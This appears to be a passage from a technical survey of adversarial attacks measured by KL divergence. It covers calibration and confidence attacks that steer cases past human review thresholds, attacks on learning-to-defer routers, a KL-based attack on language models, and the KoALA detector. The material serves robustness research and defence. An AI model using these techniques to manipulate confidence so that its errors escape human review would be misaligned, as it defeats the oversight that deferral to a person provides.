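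Power iteration picks the sign of each perturbation at random, so two very similar sentences can end up in distant clusters, a weakness the method's inventors don't discuss. Choosing the sign that lowers the probability of the predicted class might help.

### Thresholds and deferral to a person

Many systems act on a prediction only if the classifier is confident enough, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls selective prediction. Otherwise the model abstains, and a human expert or a stronger model may take over. An attacker can therefore change what such a system does by changing the classifier's confidence, even if the predicted label stays the same.

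Suppose that a system accepts the classifier's label if its probability is at least 0.9 and otherwise sends the picture to a person. The clean output is (0.94, 0.04, 0.02), so the system accepts "cat". A perturbation that moves the output to (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) sends the picture to a person, although the label is still cat. The forward KL is 0.040 nats. The smallest forward KL that takes the top probability down to 0.9 is

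0.94 ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.10) = 0.010

while a label flip would need at least 0.51 nats. The decision is therefore much easier to change than the label.

That doesn't make the KL attack a good test of the threshold. Here are three changes in the top probability, with the other classes keeping their proportions:

| Top probability | Forward KL | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.94 to 0.85 | 0.040 | accepted, then sent to a person |
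| 0.94 to 0.999 | 0.188 | accepted both times |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.070 | sent to a person, then accepted |

If the budget allows both of the first two changes, a KL attack produces the second, and the decision stays the same. A tester who knows the threshold should instead raise or lower the top probability towards it, depending on which side the clean output is on. The third change is the most dangerous if the label is wrong, because no person will see the mistake.

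Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attack confidence directly. They take one step that lowers the confidence if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. Whenever the step changes the predicted label, they halve it and try again. The attack requires the true labels or a good guess at them.

An attack on EfficientNet-B0, tested on ImageNet, used steps of at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, little more than one of the 255 brightness levels. Accuracy stayed at 77.67%, but almost all of the most confident 20% of predictions were now wrong. When predictions are accepted most confident first, the error rate among them, averaged over every possible share to accept, rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. The highest average possible without changing a predicted label is w(1 + ln(1/w)), where w is the share of wrong predictions.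 It occurs when every wrong prediction ranks above every right one. Here w = 0.2233, so the maximum is 55.8%, which the attack nearly reached.

Later work calls these calibration attacks. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the pictures it classifies with a confidence of 0.8. The expected calibration error is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps.

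Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 using only its outputs. Their attack to lower confidence without changing any predicted label reduced average confidence from 0.916 to 0.465 and raised calibration error from 0.052 to 0.540, while accuracy stayed at 88.1%. Raising confidence instead increased calibration error only to 0.124, because the network was already confident and usually right.

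Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For pictures with a confidence near 0.9, a 10-point drop took 8.5 queries on average, and a 10-point rise took 36.5. Softmax partly explains the difference. If only the top logit changes, it must fall by 0.81 to lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.80, but rise by 2.40 to raise it to 0.99.

Some detectors that work on ordinary attacks also work less well here. SpectralDefense, for example, separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones perfectly, scoring 100 where guessing gives 50. It scored 70.5 on the version that only lowers confidence.

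Adversarial training gives partial protection. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) maximise the cross-entropy on the true label, but allow only perturbations that keep the predicted label. With a budget of 2/255, this attack raised the calibration error of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 from 3.70% to 47.23%. An adversarially trained version was worse calibrated on clean images, with an error of 9.03%, but the strongest attack at that budget raised it only to 13.54%.

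Emde and colleagues also derive guarantees from randomized smoothing, which can give a range for the confidence under any perturbation within a Euclidean budget. If a correct prediction's confidence is guaranteed to stay between 0.7 and 0.95, its squared error is at most (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Averaging these limits over the test set bounds the Brier score, a squared-error measure of confidence. Calibration error is harder to bound because images can move between confidence bins, and Emde and colleagues only approximate its worst case.

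None of these attacks maximises the divergence from the clean output. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, do use a KL divergence, but they minimise it, and the reference is the uniform distribution U over C classes:

KL(q‖U) = ln C − entropy of q

Minimising the KL divergence between a classifier's output and a uniform distribution makes the output as uncertain as possible. One attack does this to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as bank accounts linked by payments. The attacker adds or removes links to one node. If the label changes, the attack switches to a cross-entropy loss that tries to restore it. For example, a fraudulent account's fraud score might fall from 99% to 60%, which is too low for automatic action.

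In a test on 100 nodes, the full method lowered confidence by 0.364 on average, compared with 0.285 for an earlier gradient attack and 0.237 for random changes to the links. The KL loss accounts for some of the improvement. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, replacing the earlier loss with the KL loss raised the calibration error from 0.048 to 0.073 for a model calibrated by temperature scaling. Adding the other parts of the method raised it further, to 0.089. For a model calibrated with DCGC, a graph-based method, the full attack hardly changed the calibration error.

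Some systems train a separate component to decide which model or person handles each case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) defines attacks on that component. An untargeted attack succeeds if the case goes to anyone but the best choice, and a targeted attack succeeds if it goes to a particular expert, who might be paid per case. The component is itself a classifier whose classes are the available models and people, so these attacks are label flips, and everything about choosing a loss for label flips applies to them.

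The KL divergence is more useful when the tester doesn't know how others will use the probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, no class probability can change by more than the square root of half the KL divergence. If the largest divergence within the budget were 0.005 nats, no class probability could change by more than 0.05, whatever threshold someone chose later. But a KL attack gives only a lower bound on the largest divergence.

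### Language models

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) propose choosing an altered text that maximises the KL divergence between the model's output distributions on the clean and altered texts. They count the attack as successful if the altered text means the same as the clean one but the model gives a different, wrong answer.

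The most probable answer can change only if the distribution changes, so the attack maximises the divergence to make a different answer more likely. But a large divergence may only mean that the model has become more certain of its original answer, as with the cat classifier.

Language models pose a further problem because a different token need not mean a different answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France starts its answer with "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "The" with probability 0.1, and a perturbation swaps the two probabilities. The forward KL is 1.76 nats and the most probable token has changed, but the new answer may be "The capital is Paris."

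The distribution matters more when the model samples its tokens than when it always takes the most probable one. If a wrong first token rises from 0.01 to 0.20, the most probable token stays the same, but one answer in five starts with the wrong token. The forward KL is 0.18 nats. The changed distribution is itself a failure here, although the tester still has to check which tokens gained probability.

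Zhang, Jin and colleagues approximate the KL divergence as ½(x′ − x)ᵀF(x′ − x), where x and x′ are vectors representing the clean and perturbed texts and F is the Fisher information matrix. Like the same formula for images, this approximation holds only for small changes. However, they require x′ to have length 1, which doesn't keep it close to x.

A bigger difficulty is that an attacker without access to the model's parameters doesn't know F. They estimate it as the inverse of the average of (x′ − x)(x′ − x)ᵀ over a set of N texts, without using the attacked model's outputs. With this estimate, the sum of (x′ − x)ᵀF(x′ − x) over those texts equals N times the number of dimensions, whatever the altered vectors are. So even if the resulting texts change many answers, that is little evidence that a higher KL divergence was the cause.

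*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies the confidence that a model states in words. The attacks increased GPT-4's calibration error in most cases. Stated confidence is part of the generated text and can differ from the token probabilities, so a KL objective on those probabilities would not measure it directly.

### Detecting attacks

A defender can also use the KL divergence to detect perturbed pictures, but normally has no clean version for comparison. Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, therefore compare each picture with typical examples of the classes:

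1. Turn the picture into a list of features, scaled to be positive and sum to 1.
2. Compute KL(c‖p) between each class's prototype c and the picture's features p, and predict the class with the smallest value. For CIFAR-10, the prototype is the average of the class's training pictures.
3. Make a second prediction by counting, for each class, the features that differ from the prototype by more than 0.75 times the average difference. The class with the lowest count wins.
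4. If the two predictions agree, return that class. If they disagree, report an attack and give no label.

The KL divergence is meant to respond to small changes in many features, while the count is meant to respond to large changes in a few. The detector succeeds if it flags attacked images without flagging too many clean ones.

Li and Shoukry prove that, under certain conditions, no perturbation can make both measures favour the same wrong class:

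- The features and prototypes are positive and sum to 1.
- The total change in the features is at most ε.
- No feature changes by more than 3/16 of its clean value.
- Both predictions are correct on the clean picture.
- The prototypes of the true and wrong classes differ in at least one feature by more than a threshold that depends on ε.

The first condition is easy to meet by applying softmax to the features. The others are more restrictive. A budget on pixel values limits the change in the features only if the network doesn't amplify the perturbation too much. The third condition also rules out many of the large changes that the count is supposed to catch, because it lets a feature of 0.10 move only between about 0.081 and 0.119. If both predictions stay correct under attack, the detector doesn't flag the input, but it returns the right label.

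In tests with PGD at 2/255, the detector made no mistakes on images that met the theorem's conditions. These included 3,345 CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-18, but only 510 of 5,000 Tiny ImageNet images for CLIP, a model trained on images with text. On the remaining CIFAR-10 images, the detector caught 42% of attacks.

Over all pictures at that budget, the detector caught 81% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 85% on Tiny ImageNet. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 94% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on Tiny ImageNet. If the tests had equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, which fits the reported accuracies, the detector also flagged about 5% of clean pictures on CIFAR-10 and 43% on Tiny ImageNet, the latter far too high for most uses.

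The better-known CIFAR-10 result, with 97% of attacks caught and 96% precision, comes from an extended version called KoALA+, which adds a third similarity measure and features that encode the class. In a separate comparison at the same budget, KoALA+ detected only 71% of PGD attacks. That comparison left out pictures whose clean version had raised an alarm, but there were too few of these to explain the gap, so the two tests probably differed in other ways.
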